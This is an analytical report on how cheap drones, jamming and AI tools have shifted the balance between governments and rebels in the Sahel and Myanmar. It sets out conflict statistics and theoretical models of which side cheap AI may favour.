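Corey-Boulet and colleagues write that cheap drones have ended the air superiority of governments in the Sahel. Milnes told them that in the past "the state always had the monopoly of the sky". A government loses that monopoly as soon as the rebels can fly anything, but it still has air superiority as long as it can use the air much more freely and with much greater effect than they can.

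Governments in the Sahel no longer have a monopoly on drones. Rebels scout from the air and have struck the bases from which the government flies. Corey-Boulet and colleagues quote Mali's foreign minister, Abdoulaye Diop, who in November 2026 called the army's ability to adapt to drone attacks "a critical issue". In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (2026), Nate Allen concludes that easier access to drones has given armed groups across the continent an advantage, and that governments will need layered defences.

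Recorded air strikes by Malian and Russian forces more than doubled after the April offensive, which suggests that they still had air superiority. On 10 and 11 November the army claimed strikes in the far north, near Timbuktu and near Sikasso in the south, a spread that no rebel group could match, according to *Kidal : Trois frappes aériennes contre un point d’intérêt terroriste* (2026). The army has reason to exaggerate the strikes' effect but less reason to invent the flights. Ramadane's explanation for leaving Kidal is more persuasive because a rebel spokesman would not willingly advertise the strength of Russian air power, although he may also have preferred that explanation to admitting a deal.

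It is unclear whether drones caused any of the government's aircraft losses. In ACLED's *Battle for Anefis* (2026), Nsaibia describes both sides using more sophisticated drones there in July, but does not link them to the jet and helicopter that the government lost. After the helicopter loss at Kouakourou later that month, JNIM released drone footage of the wreck, which ACLED took as a sign that drones were becoming more important for scouting and finding targets. Some accounts credit FLA drones with helping to down a helicopter, but disagree on when it happened. Al Jazeera places it near Tessalit in July 2024, while Dass dates the Tessalit case to February 2025 and places the July 2024 case in Kidal.

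A more cautious 2025 forecast, allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, fits these events better. It predicted that governments' advantage in the air would narrow as armed groups adopted drones. In Mali, that advantage has narrowed most over army posts, where a drone costing a few hundred dollars can now threaten soldiers who have no way to stop it. Militant attacks killed 3,435 people in the first seven months of 2026, 35% more than in the same months of 2024, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026). Drone attacks increased over the same period, but the alliance between JNIM and the FLA also grew, and no study has separated their effects on deaths.

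### Foreign training

Ramadane told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained the separatists to use drones during a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. About ten months later, the group's drone team flew its first attacks at Tinzaouaten. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took any direct part in its operations, but Africa Corps alleged that Ukrainian and European mercenaries fought at Kidal and Gao in April 2026.

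On 2 November 2026 Ukraine's foreign ministry denied claims from Mali and Niger that it was backing illegal armed groups and meddling in the region. Ukraine's military and intelligence services did not respond to questions. Ukraine has a motive, since it attacks Russian forces far from its own front and acknowledges sinking a Russian warship in a Libyan port in November. But nobody has identified the trainers. Ramadane's account and the ministry's denial could both be true if private volunteers ran the course, or if the ministry meant only present policy. Ramadane's direct testimony from one of the groups involved makes some Ukrainian training likely, but it does not establish that the Ukrainian state ordered it.

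Thirty days of the Ukrainian course at ten hours a day would have given each FLA pilot 300 hours of training, well short of the 480 that Lyammouri and Milnes estimate for Gao. Either the FLA did much of its own training afterwards or their estimate is too high. JNIM made its first drone attack at about the time of the course, so the FLA's new skills did not get it started. Dass thinks JNIM benefited later, when Colonel Hussein Ghulam, an FLA officer linked to drone operations, joined it in mid-2024. JNIM's drone activity was already rising before he joined and kept rising afterwards, and Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine whether the Ukrainian training had reached JNIM.

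United Nations experts reported that 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East arrived around Lake Chad in late 2024 to help ISWAP obtain, assemble and use drones. ISWAP's first armed drone attack followed in December, which is consistent with the trainers having helped. Knowledge also spreads through online videos and captured equipment. Lyammouri and Milnes found that one group now sometimes matches another's advance within two months. Karen Allen of the Institute for Security Studies points out in allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026) that African armies are also learning from Ukraine.

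### Little sign of AI guidance

People appear to steer the rebels' drones. The press called the Gao attack a "swarm", but Lyammouri and Milnes note that it does not meet NATO's definition, which requires the drones to act autonomously and communicate with one another in flight. The attack used 18 pilots for 25 drones, so each pilot was responsible for only one or two. None of the six attack methods they document depends on AI guidance. Videos in which a drone seems to lock on to a vehicle do not prove that AI guided it, because a skilled pilot can produce the same footage.

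Lyammouri made a stronger claim in February 2026, telling Al Jazeera that offline AI tools were speeding up drone adoption and could help drones avoid detection and jamming. He gave no example of a drone in the Sahel that had used such a tool. He described more concretely the use of open-weight models to produce training material, images and press releases. Analysts in the same article treated AI-controlled swarms as a likely next stage.

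AI guidance could still matter to groups that are short of drones. Lyammouri and Milnes cite Ukrainian data showing that skilled pilots hit their targets two to three times as often as novices. If software made novices as accurate as skilled pilots, a group could expect as many hits from 100 drones as novices now get from 200 or 300. This extrapolation assumes the software would work as well in desert heat and dust as it does in Ukraine.

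## How Myanmar's army caught up with rebel drones

Rebels in the Sahel are short of drones, but for several years Myanmar's rebels could buy them in bulk from Chinese shops and websites. Between 2021 and 2024, drones helped them overrun bases that the army had held for decades. The army then copied their methods, jammed their drones and conscripted tens of thousands of people, while China restricted the rebels' supplies and pressed some groups to stop fighting. By February 2025 the army was carrying out more drone strikes than the rebels. By late 2026 it had retaken important towns and roads but not most of the countryside, and the war was far from over.

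### Farm drones against fortified bases

Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Hundreds of new armed groups then formed, many called People's Defence Forces (PDFs), and fought alongside ethnic armies that had been at war with the state for decades. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) explains why the new groups turned to drones. They had wide public support but few guns and little ammunition, so they could ambush a patrol but not attack a fortified post. Chinese agricultural drones were already common in Myanmar and could carry explosives over a wall.

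ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the first rebel drone attack to December 2021, in the central region of Sagaing. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 rebel drone strike events at over 600 places, roughly eight times as many as researchers have counted in the Sahel. This understates the number of strikes, because ACLED counts all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event. It also records strikes made during a battle as part of the battle, so the count misses much of the drone use in the largest offensives.

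The most important of these offensives was Operation 1027, which began on 27 October 2023. Three ethnic armies, the Arakan Army, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA) and the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), had spent months preparing it and buying drones. They overran about 180 bases within a few weeks, according to the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. Their drones dropped around 20,000 bombs, which a soldier who retreated from one battle said fell "like rain".

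Ethnic armies had held the mountains for decades but could not take the army's hilltop forts and garrison towns, because they had no aircraft and little artillery. Arnold argues that drones let them bombard these places, and that the heavy weapons they captured made the next attack easier. In 2024 rebels elsewhere followed their example, and the army lost a regional military headquarters for the first time, at Lashio. Arnold cites a BBC estimate that by the end of that year rebels held more than 40% of the country, while the army had stable control of only about a fifth.

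Drones were only one reason for these victories. Three years of war had worn the army down, and the three ethnic armies, which had mostly stayed out of the fighting since the coup, were among the best armed in the country. China could probably have stopped them, but it was angry about online scam centres run by clans allied with the army. Smaller battles give the clearest sign that drones mattered in their own right. ACLED credits drones with the capture of Shadaw, an eastern town that rebels took without a firefight or casualties.

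Drones also let rebels attack far behind the front. In November 2024 they sent 24 drones against an air base and an infantry base at Meiktila in central Myanmar, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. The attack took nearly a year to plan, and the rebels lost a dozen drones in trials and in the operation. Arnold judges that such raids were too rare to keep the army's jets on the ground.

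### The army builds its own drone force

Before Operation 1027, the army used drones mainly for surveillance. Its jets already flew unopposed, so it saw little reason to buy cheap commercial models. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China, and in July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare to train field units, according to Arnold. China also helped Myanmar's factories make drones and bombs. Russia supplied surveillance drones and jamming equipment, and Arnold thinks Russian advisers probably passed on tactics from Ukraine.

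Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's report, says in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) that the army can order "a thousand drones" from China at once, while rebels may spend three months trying to get two.

ACLED's monthly figures, reported by DW, show the army overtaking the rebels in drone use. A separate count in Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) suggests the army then widened its lead.

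| Period | Rebel drone strikes | Army drone strikes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Over 130 | 5 or 6 | ACLED, in DW |
| February 2025 | Fewer than 40 | Nearly 50 | ACLED, in DW |
| 1 January to 25 February 2026 | 12 | 40 | Myanmar Peace Monitor |

The two organisations count differently, so only the ratio between the sides can be compared across the table. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the rebels' monthly total fell by about 90 and the army's rose by about 45, so roughly two thirds of the change in the gap came from rebels flying less. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because January 2024 was the height of rebel drone use, and clashes in the north fell soon afterwards when China stepped in.

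By May 2025 the army had carried out more than 570 drone strikes in at least 340 places. The strikes killed at least 191 people, of whom at least 158 (83%) were civilians. The true civilian share of all drone deaths is probably lower, because ACLED leaves out strikes during battles, when the dead are more likely to be fighters. Su Mon Thant told DW that army drones were killing many more rebels than local media reported. But the later count shows that the army often aims at civilians. Of the army's 40 strikes in early 2026, 26 hit civilian targets such as villages, hospitals, schools and camps for displaced people.

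Ordinary aircraft remained the army's main air weapon. The army carried out 197 air strikes in the first five months of 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in 2025. Drones made these strikes more useful by finding targets. The army also began to let lower-ranking commanders call in aircraft directly, according to Reuters' *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (December 2025). Su Mon Thant, drawing on media reports and interviews with fighters, told Reuters that the combination had made air strikes more precise.

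The army has also added cheap crewed aircraft. It drops bombs from paramotors, which are motorized paragliders, and gyrocopters, which are small rotorcraft. ACLED recorded 69 gyrocopter incidents in 2025 and 74 in the first four months of 2026, according to The Guardian.

### What turned the war

The army's recovery had several causes. They overlapped so closely in 2024 and 2025 that nobody has measured their effects separately, but their timing and how each one worked give some idea of how much each mattered.

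By copying the rebels, the army gained the same cheap bombers and had more money to spend on them. This mattered most where rebels had to attack or defend a fixed place. In December 2024 the Kachin Independence Army (KIA), an ethnic army in the north, attacked the town of Bhamo and soon took its airport. The assault then stalled, which ACLED attributes to army drones that could detect fighters at night. The TNLA took several months in 2024 to capture Kyaukme, a town on the road to China. The army retook it in three weeks in October 2025, after daily air strikes had flattened large parts of it.

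The rebels' earlier success had made them easier to hit, as the conditions Kurtz, Lacher and Tull set out would suggest. According to Arnold, guerrillas who had once attacked and withdrawn were now defending towns, where the army could concentrate its jets, artillery and drones.

Jamming took away much of the rebels' advantage. A drone that loses its radio link crashes, flies home or hovers until its battery runs out. The army had owned a few jammers since early in the war, but during 2024 it received better ones from Russia and China and distributed them widely. By May 2025 almost all its major bases had them, according to a defector whom ACLED interviewed. One small group in Sagaing lost seven drones to jammers and went back to fighting on the ground, though richer groups such as the KIA coped better.

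Jamming and the fall in rebel strikes both took place during 2024, which supports jamming as a main reason for the fall. Jamming also explains why rebels who still had drones flew them less. ACLED found that groups became more cautious and used drones only where they thought it was safe.

Myanmar is therefore better evidence than the Sahel that a hard-pressed army can make cheap drones less effective, because defenders in the Sahel rarely had any counter-drone equipment. But nobody has published a count of how many drones the jammers in Myanmar stopped, so there is no measured success rate to replace the one Lyammouri and Milnes had to estimate in their simulation.

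Jammers do not stop infantry. In the battle for Falam, a town near the Indian border, the last government troops kept their jammers on while jets bombed the attackers. The rebels took the troops' base with small arms, although the army later recaptured the town. Jamming can also harm bystanders. In November 2023 a jammed rebel drone carrying a bomb crashed into a monastery in Muse, destroying it and injuring a novice monk.

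Both sides now use jamming as well as drones. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reported in September 2026 that the Arakan Army was bringing down army drones around a besieged air defence base. Some were large drones carrying food and ammunition to the trapped soldiers.

Conscription gave the army soldiers to occupy the areas it bombed. The government began enforcing a conscription law in February 2024, after the army had shrunk sharply. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, estimated the army at about 134,000 people in 2025, down from 400,000 before the coup. Reuters reported in December 2025 that 70,000 to 80,000 conscripts had joined. Rebels who fought in central Myanmar that October described wave after wave of infantry, some apparently advancing at gunpoint. Two rebel fighters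 said government troops used to flee once their losses mounted.

Better leadership helped too. After Operation 1027, the army replaced many officers who had been appointed through favouritism and gave exhausted units more rest. In Berman and colleagues' model, soldiers and competent officers both raise *h(m)*.

China's direct pressure on rebel groups is the cause whose effects are easiest to see. According to an analyst interviewed by the BBC, Beijing does not especially like the military government, but it feared that the state would collapse. It closed border gates, froze assets and detained leaders of groups that depend on access to China. The MNDAA signed a ceasefire in January 2025 and handed Lashio back in April. The United Wa State Army, the best-armed group on the Chinese border, agreed to stop supplying weapons and ammunition to other rebels. The TNLA accepted a ceasefire in October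 and gave up the towns of Mogok and Momeik.

Lashio, Mogok and Momeik returned to the army through negotiation, so its drones can at most explain why the rebels agreed to talk. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* (2026) reports that the army had retaken 17 towns by mid-May 2026, and that the other 14 mostly fell to combined air and ground attacks. But Chinese pressure probably affected those battles too. The rebels lost them largely because they were short of fighters and ammunition, and the ceasefires freed government troops for other fronts.

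Captain Zin Yaw, who left the army after the coup, says in DMG's *Junta shows signs of resurgence as resistance forces face mounting challenges* (2026) that the army had not necessarily become much stronger, and that the rebels had lost momentum while they rebuilt their ranks and stocks. The drone figures fit his view, since they changed mostly because of the rebels' decline. In the fight for territory, the rebels' shortage of ammunition and the army's new conscripts probably mattered at least as much as the army's drones.

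### How much China's export limits explain

China also tried to cut off the rebels' drones. In September 2024 a deputy minister from Myanmar asked China to block exports of drone parts and other dual-use items (products with both civilian and military uses) to the rebels. China began restricting these exports in November. It continued its own sales to the army, so the policy favored the army over the rebels.

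An agricultural drone that rebels could buy for about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 by 2025, according to an expert whom ACLED interviewed. A group with $60,000 could buy 20 drones at the old price but only nine at the new one. Jamming further reduces the number of attacks the group can make. If, to use invented numbers, each drone flew ten attacks before the group lost it and jamming cut this to five, the group's 200 attacks would fall to 90 through the higher price alone, to 100 through jamming alone, and to 45 through both.

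The export limits explain only part of the price rise. ACLED also cites inflation, the fall of Myanmar's currency, the kyat, and the closure of some Chinese border crossings, which forced rebels to use longer and costlier routes. China also decided on the border closures, but partly to press ethnic armies into ceasefires rather than to stop drones. The kyat's role depends on how the expert converted prices to dollars. At market exchange rates, a weaker kyat would not by itself raise the dollar price of an imported drone. At an older or official rate, some of the increase would only reflect the conversion. The figure comes from one person and covers one type of drone, and the simplest one-way drones still cost a few hundred dollars.

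The stronger reason not to give the export limits too much credit is that rebel strikes had been falling sharply since early 2024, months before China acted. The limits probably deepened the decline by making it harder to replace drones lost to jamming. The leader of a rebel drone unit in the east, who uses the alias 3D, told DW that the Chinese rules had made it "really, really hard" to buy or build more.

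China's limits slowed the rebels' purchases but did not end them, according to Zachary Abuza, who studies insurgencies at the National War College in Washington. He told DW that rebels had people searching the technology markets of southern China for parts. Other routes also remain open. On 30 November 2026 Radio Free Asia reported that Myanmar's ruler, Min Aung Hlaing, had asked Thailand's prime minister to block drone exports, which suggests that the Chinese measures had not been enough.

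### Towns and roads, but not the countryside

Rebels had captured 104 towns since the coup, and the army had retaken 17 of them by mid-May 2026, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor. ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026) puts the number retaken at about 27 by July. The two organisations probably define a town or its capture differently, because the army had retaken only five towns in the first four and a half months of the year and is unlikely to have taken ten more in the next two and a half. Even by ACLED's count, the army had recovered only about a quarter of the towns it had lost.

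The army concentrated on the places that mattered most to it, including the roads from Mandalay, the second-largest city, towards the Chinese border and from Karen State to the Thai border, and towns where it wanted to hold the election that began in December 2025. Myanmar Peace Monitor recorded 3,163 air strikes in 177 townships (local administrative areas), and 639 of them fell on 15 townships that the army later retook. That is about 43 strikes per township, compared with about 16 in each of the others. If recapturing a town takes that much bombing as well as infantry, the army cannot do it everywhere at once.

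Taking a town also did not give the army control of its surroundings. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support* judged at the end of 2025 that the army could not effectively control the areas it had recently retaken, where fighting had destroyed a lot of property and returning residents found few services. Arnold found that drones were much less useful outside concentrated battles in and around towns. After the army pushed them out, rebels regrouped in the countryside and went back to ambushing convoys.

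The army's violence also varies with how firmly it controls an area. In the contested villages of central Myanmar, its soldiers burn houses and kill people in groups. Across the country, it committed more than a dozen mass killings in the first half of 2026, with over 450 civilian deaths, according to ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026). In the cities it holds securely, it relies more on arrests and finds opponents by linking AI-enabled cameras to identity records and biometric data. By its own figures, it detained more than 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026.

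Arnold and ACLED attribute the army's battlefield gains to commercial drones, jammers, jets and soldiers, and discuss AI only in relation to surveillance. Kalyvas's account of territory predicts this pattern, which also matches the evidence on camera networks from China and Africa.

### The war in late 2026

In 2026 the army had the upper hand but was not close to victory. Ground clashes levelled off after 2024, while air strikes kept rising until they peaked in 2025, according to *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026), an analysis of ACLED data by the Myanmar news organisation DVB. ACLED recorded fewer strikes in 2026 but found them deadlier, because groups of two to five jets attacked the same target repeatedly. In August, ACLED expected the army to move troops into the central regions of Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay, but thought a decisive victory unlikely. Young people were leaving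 the country to avoid conscription, which limits how many soldiers the army can find.

Rebels still attack with drones. In February the KIA and its allies reportedly destroyed a radar station at an air base in the northern city of Myitkyina, according to Mizzima's *Myitkyina airport targeted by FPV drones*. After another rebel attack on an air base in September, DVB described the drone war as widening.

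On 10 November, ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) reported a state media claim that the army had captured a rebel headquarters and ten other bases in the south. The rebels' parallel government and the Karen National Union, an ethnic rebel group, disputed the claim the next day, according to Radio Free Asia. In Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026), also from November, rebel officials said the army had turned to first-person-view drones near the Thai border after heavy infantry losses and Thai protests about stray artillery shells.

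The army was also struggling to hold territory it had regained. A year after the TNLA handed over Mogok, fighting continued around the town and the army had to send a convoy there, according to DVB's *Military sends convoy to Mogok as clashes persist one year after handover* (2026). On 24 November, DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reported that the KIA had cut a military supply route from Mandalay.

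The largest test is in Rakhine, the western state that the Arakan Army almost entirely controls. Myanmar's army began an all-out counteroffensive there around the start of September. In late November, its strikes on rebel-held areas in western and eastern Myanmar killed 49 people and injured more than 90, according to Militarnyi's *Myanmar Military Strikes Rebel-Held Areas, Killing 49 and Injuring More Than 90* (2026). Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reported that the army had gained little ground in Rakhine by 4 December.

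## What cheap AI changes for each side

In Myanmar, cheap drones helped the rebels first and the army later. Writers on AI and insurgency, who argue mostly from theory and older technology, disagree about which side cheap AI will help elsewhere. Some expect governments to gain, some expect rebels to, and others think counter-moves and politics will matter more than the tools.

### Why governments might gain

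Armies fighting rebels collect far more information than they can analyse. *AI and Irregular Warfare* (Egel, Robinson et al., 2019) cites Project Maven, an American military programme that uses software to search drone video, and similar tools for audio and text. These tools let armies respond to events faster. A weak state has fewer analysts, and perhaps none who speak the language of a border region, so it might gain more from such software than the United States does.

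AI could also replace soldiers whom a government does not trust. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that dictatorships, which distrust their own people, would like to hand some military decisions to algorithms. Many weak states also distrust their soldiers, who may loot, desert or plot coups. A ruler can supervise a few dozen drone operators more easily than thousands of men in distant garrisons, but still needs soldiers on the ground to hold a village.

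Meserole thinks governments would gain most if AI favours whoever has the most data and computing power. A government that could buy AI products from a great power such as China or the United States might then break up a rebel network so quickly that it needed little violence. His example was Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities responded to deadly attacks with facial recognition and mass surveillance. In 2018 the Chinese company SenseTime was working on a product to recognise people and objects across 100,000 live camera feeds.

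Xinjiang is a poor guide to how AI would work in a weak state. Egel and colleagues warn that data from badly governed places are scarce, shallow and easy for an enemy to manipulate, so an army that relies on AI there may miss patterns it would otherwise have seen. They also thought in 2019 that software could not work out what the data mean, as an analyst does. That is now only partly true. Language models can translate, summarise and search intercepted speech, but they cannot supply information nobody has recorded, such as a quarrel that has turned one clan against the district governor.

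### Why rebels might gain

*Drones and the Changing Character of War* attributes the rapid spread of low-cost drones and sensors to computing hardware becoming much cheaper and lighter. Meserole describes an alternative future in which the same trend makes AI a commodity. Rebels could then add free object-recognition software to commercial drones and get weapons nearly as good as the government's at a fraction of the price. He thought this might tip the balance slightly towards the rebels.

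Other writers emphasise skills more than weapons. JISS (2025), an Israeli think tank, argues that AI and cyber tools make guerrillas more specialised and bring them closer to parity with security forces. *Irregular Warfare Part One Updating the Term and the Toolkit*, from INSS, an American military research institute, says that AI makes it easier to carry out operations that once required a state's intelligence services.

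A little direct evidence suggests that AI can do some of the work of a trained military staff, which few rebel groups have. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* quotes a former member of ISWAP, Islamic State's branch around Lake Chad. He recalled that the group learned from AI-assisted analysis to attack with smaller, better-coordinated units, after forces of 200 had suffered heavy losses. The researchers who studied this concluded that AI mostly made existing tactics more efficient. The evidence is one man's recollection, and commanders who had lost so many fighters might have drawn the same lesson without AI.

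Governments also have more to defend. An army must protect bases, convoys, mines and airfields every day, while rebels choose where and when to attack. In the Sahel, most recorded rebel drone attacks have hit fixed sites. Rebels who hide among civilians offer few such targets until they capture a town.

Meserole expected AI to strengthen insurgencies in weak or failing states while leaving them less room to operate everywhere else.

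### Why neither side might gain for long

In *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, Metz (2024), who taught at the US Army War College, calls insurgency "a deadly adaptation contest". He notes that insurgents have tended to succeed when states could not or would not reorganise their security services. He expects rebels to respond to AI-based intelligence by forming loose networks with few leaders or bases to strike.

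This would protect rebels but also limit them. Metz observes that such networks are harder to destroy than hierarchical movements but struggle to gather enough power to replace a government. Better surveillance might therefore lead to a lasting stalemate between a weak state and its insurgents. Fear of drones had a similar effect in Pakistan's tribal areas, where militants survived but could no longer move or communicate freely.

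Metz thinks the states most at risk are those connected enough to depend on global technology but unable to eradicate insurgents. In the war he imagines for 2028, frustrated young people fight mainly online behind invented leaders made with deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio), while sympathisers abroad attack businesses and government systems. The government eventually gives in. This scenario fits a middle-income country with nearly universal internet access much better than it fits rural Mali.

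Egel and colleagues expect AI to change irregular war gradually, because success depends on understanding people and politics. They are still nearly certain that armed groups will obtain AI-enabled weapons, though worse ones than America's. War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, describes a counter-move in a war between two states, where Russia reduced Ukraine's early lead in drones by building up its own drone force.

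AI could harm civilians even if neither side wins. Small Wars Journal's *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (2025) warns that AI may speed up these wars until people can no longer control them, harming the population whose support both sides want. This is a prediction, but the Israeli evidence on 20-second approvals suggests how it could happen.

### The cost of adopting a new tool

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why some armed forces benefit from an invention and others don't. Under his adoption-capacity theory, an organisation that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

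Even a rich organisation can fail to meet the second requirement. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and used the planes mainly to spot targets for the big guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could strike on its own.

When Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018, he expected armies to adopt some uses much more easily than others. Software that searches drone footage threatens nobody's status, but replacing a few expensive aircraft with swarms of cheap ones threatens the pilots who run an air force. Myanmar's army fits this pattern. Its jets flew unopposed, and it bought cheap drones in bulk only after disastrous defeats. A young rebel group with no air force has no pilots whose status drones would threaten.

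The theory is difficult to test on armed groups because scholars disagree about how to measure a group's flexibility. Horowitz used a group's age in his study of the spread of suicide bombing, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argue that size would be a better measure. The choice matters in the Sahel, where JNIM is both fairly young and large.

The theory also predicts how long an advantage lasts. Technologies with a commercial market spread faster than purely military ones, and software spreads more easily than hardware once someone has written it. The first army or rebel group to use a commercial AI tool should therefore expect its enemy to have a similar one soon. Drones, jammers and radar spread more slowly because someone must make, pay for and deliver each one.

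### Hiding and finding

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) doubt that drones have transformed war. They argue that since the 1960s sensors and guided missiles have made air warfare so deadly that each side must hide from the enemy while trying to find it. Searching is risky because a radar's signals reveal its position. Winning usually depends on better tactics, trained crews and supporting equipment rather than on one impressive weapon.

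Calcara, Gilli and colleagues tested this on three wars that other writers had called proof of a drone revolution: Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. They found that drones were vulnerable to jamming and air defences, did not remove the need for ground fighting, and did not make weak armies equal to strong ones. In a later article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, they add that most writers have simply assumed that new technology favours the attacker.

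The finding that drones do not level the field rests on three cases involving MALE drones, which need airfields and trained crews. It may not apply to rebels with drones that cost a few hundred dollars and need neither. The contest between hiding and finding still applies to them. Software that searches hours of video makes rebels easier to find, and they can respond by staying under trees, giving up phones or splitting into smaller groups. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out that cheap drones also endanger any force that gathers in one place, but a force has to gather to take or defend a town.

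Rebel drone pilots also have to hide. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, reports that jamming is the most effective way to stop drones in Ukraine, and that both sides there use tracking software to find and attack the pilots. A drone that steered itself over the last stretch of its flight would not need the radio link that jammers block, and its pilot could stop transmitting sooner. This may be the most direct way for AI to help rebels, though there is little sign of it in the Sahel so far.

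### More investment on both sides

AI may also change the balance by giving both sides more of what they already have. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that growing investment can help the attacker at first and the defender later, even if both sides always invest equally.

Their model of a ground attack illustrates the reasoning. This version uses ten army posts and invented numbers. The defenders do not know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers concentrate their forces. No more than 100 fighters on either side can usefully fight at one post, and each defender stops two attackers.

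| Fighters on each side | Posts attacked | Defenders at each post | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 80 |
| 200 | 2 | 20 | 120 |
| 300 | 3 | 30 | 120 |
| 400 | 4 | 40 | 80 |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 0 |

Growth helps the attackers at first, because they can exploit more gaps, and later helps the defenders as the gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for unknown software flaws. They expect growth in drone swarms to help attackers at first, and think it plausible, though far from certain, that defenders would eventually fill the air around a target with their own drones. They are more doubtful about missile defence, where interceptors would get in one another's way.

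Most posts in the Sahel have hardly any defences against drones, so they seem to be in the early stage where attackers gain. Few weak states could afford to move past this stage by giving hundreds of posts the linked defences that Lyammouri and Milnes simulated.

Having fewer posts is a cheaper way to close the gaps. If the government in the example kept only five, 200 defenders would let 40 attackers through instead of 120. But it would also give up the villages around the other five, and with them much of its chance of receiving tips.

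The model is about attackers and defenders, and it does not apply directly to governments and rebels because each side plays both roles. An army hunting rebels in the bush, for example, is the attacker. The model also assumes that both sides' forces grow together. In Myanmar the army's drone force grew while the rebels' shrank, so the army's recovery does not test the model.

### What rebel spies add

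*Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics* (Sonin and Wright, 2024) adds that rebels can scout targets before they attack. In its model, a government can defend only some of its sites and chooses them at random, because rebels would exploit any predictable pattern. Rebels then scout every site, receive reports that may be wrong, and decide where to attack. An attack can succeed only at an undefended site, and even there it may fail.

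Suppose a government defends six of ten posts, and attacks succeed half the time on undefended posts and never on defended ones. Rebels who pick a post at random have a 40% chance of choosing an undefended one, and so a 20% chance of success. If their scouts are right 80% of the time, 73% of the posts they report as undefended really are, and the chance of success rises to about 36%. Better information should also lead rebels to launch more attacks on fewer sites.

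Sonin and Wright tested the model with American military records of the war in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. The Taliban taxed opium, so Sonin and Wright used weather, soil and the previous year's national harvest to estimate how much income each of the country's 398 districts could provide. They then compared the 70 districts where soldiers had caught insurgents watching bases and patrols in 2006 with the rest.

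Higher potential opium income led to more attacks, including complex attacks on several targets at once. The effect on complex attacks was nearly five times as large in districts where the Taliban had been spying. Casualties among Afghan government forces rose with opium income in those districts but did not clearly change in the others. Attacks also became more concentrated in certain places and times of day, as the model predicts.

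Money and information therefore seem to work best together. But the 70 districts may differ in other ways. The Taliban may have spied where it was already strongest. If so, good local organisation, as well as spying, partly explains why extra money bought better attacks. The records also include only the spying that soldiers noticed.

A small drone can watch a base that no informer can enter, and software could help rebels spot changes in guard routines. If that gave rebels good information in districts where they now have none, Sonin and Wright's results suggest that they would do more damage with each dollar they raised. An army that cannot defend every post could respond by making the posts rebels scout look stronger than they are.

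### Where the bottleneck lies

Better information helps only until something else runs short. Suppose a government intercepts 10,000 calls a month. Its analysts have time to review 500, and 1% of those yield a lead, so they find five. Software that reviews all 10,000 with the same success rate finds 100, or twenty times as many. But if the army has enough vehicles, fuel and willing soldiers to act on ten leads a month, its operations only double, from five to ten.

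An army able to act on 80 leads would go from five operations to 80 with the same software. The two armies differ in their ability to act on leads, which Shapiro and Siegel call *γ*. Once the weak army has the software, every new unit adds operations. Before, the army could act on more leads than it had, so extra units would have had nothing to do.

The increase in operations may understate the army's gain. If 20 of the 100 leads concern commanders and the software can identify them, the army can direct all ten operations at commanders. Typically, only one of its original five leads would have concerned a commander, so operations against commanders would rise tenfold. But identifying these leads requires reliable records of who the commanders are, which a weak state often lacks.

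Rebels face limits too. Suppose a group has three trained pilots, who can each carry out five attacks a month, and smugglers who bring in 25 one-way drones a month. The group can make 15 attacks a month. Software that let any fighter fly would raise this to 25, the most its drone supply allows. If the price of drones then doubled and the group's budget stayed the same, it could afford only 12, fewer than its three pilots could fly without the software.

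Better accuracy lets a group get more hits from a limited supply of drones. If the software also raised the share of attacks that hit from 20% to 40%, the group's hits would rise from three to ten, while its attacks would rise only from 15 to 25. This matters in the Sahel, where Lyammouri and Milnes think drones are scarcer than skilled pilots, although their own estimate of the training behind the Gao attack suggests that skill is expensive too.

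### Who gets the technology first

The centralised future Meserole describes favours governments only if great powers sell AI to them and not to their enemies. Egel and colleagues think that great powers may deliberately give AI tools to armed groups, as they already do with conventional weapons. In that case, data and computing power would favour whichever side had the more generous sponsor.

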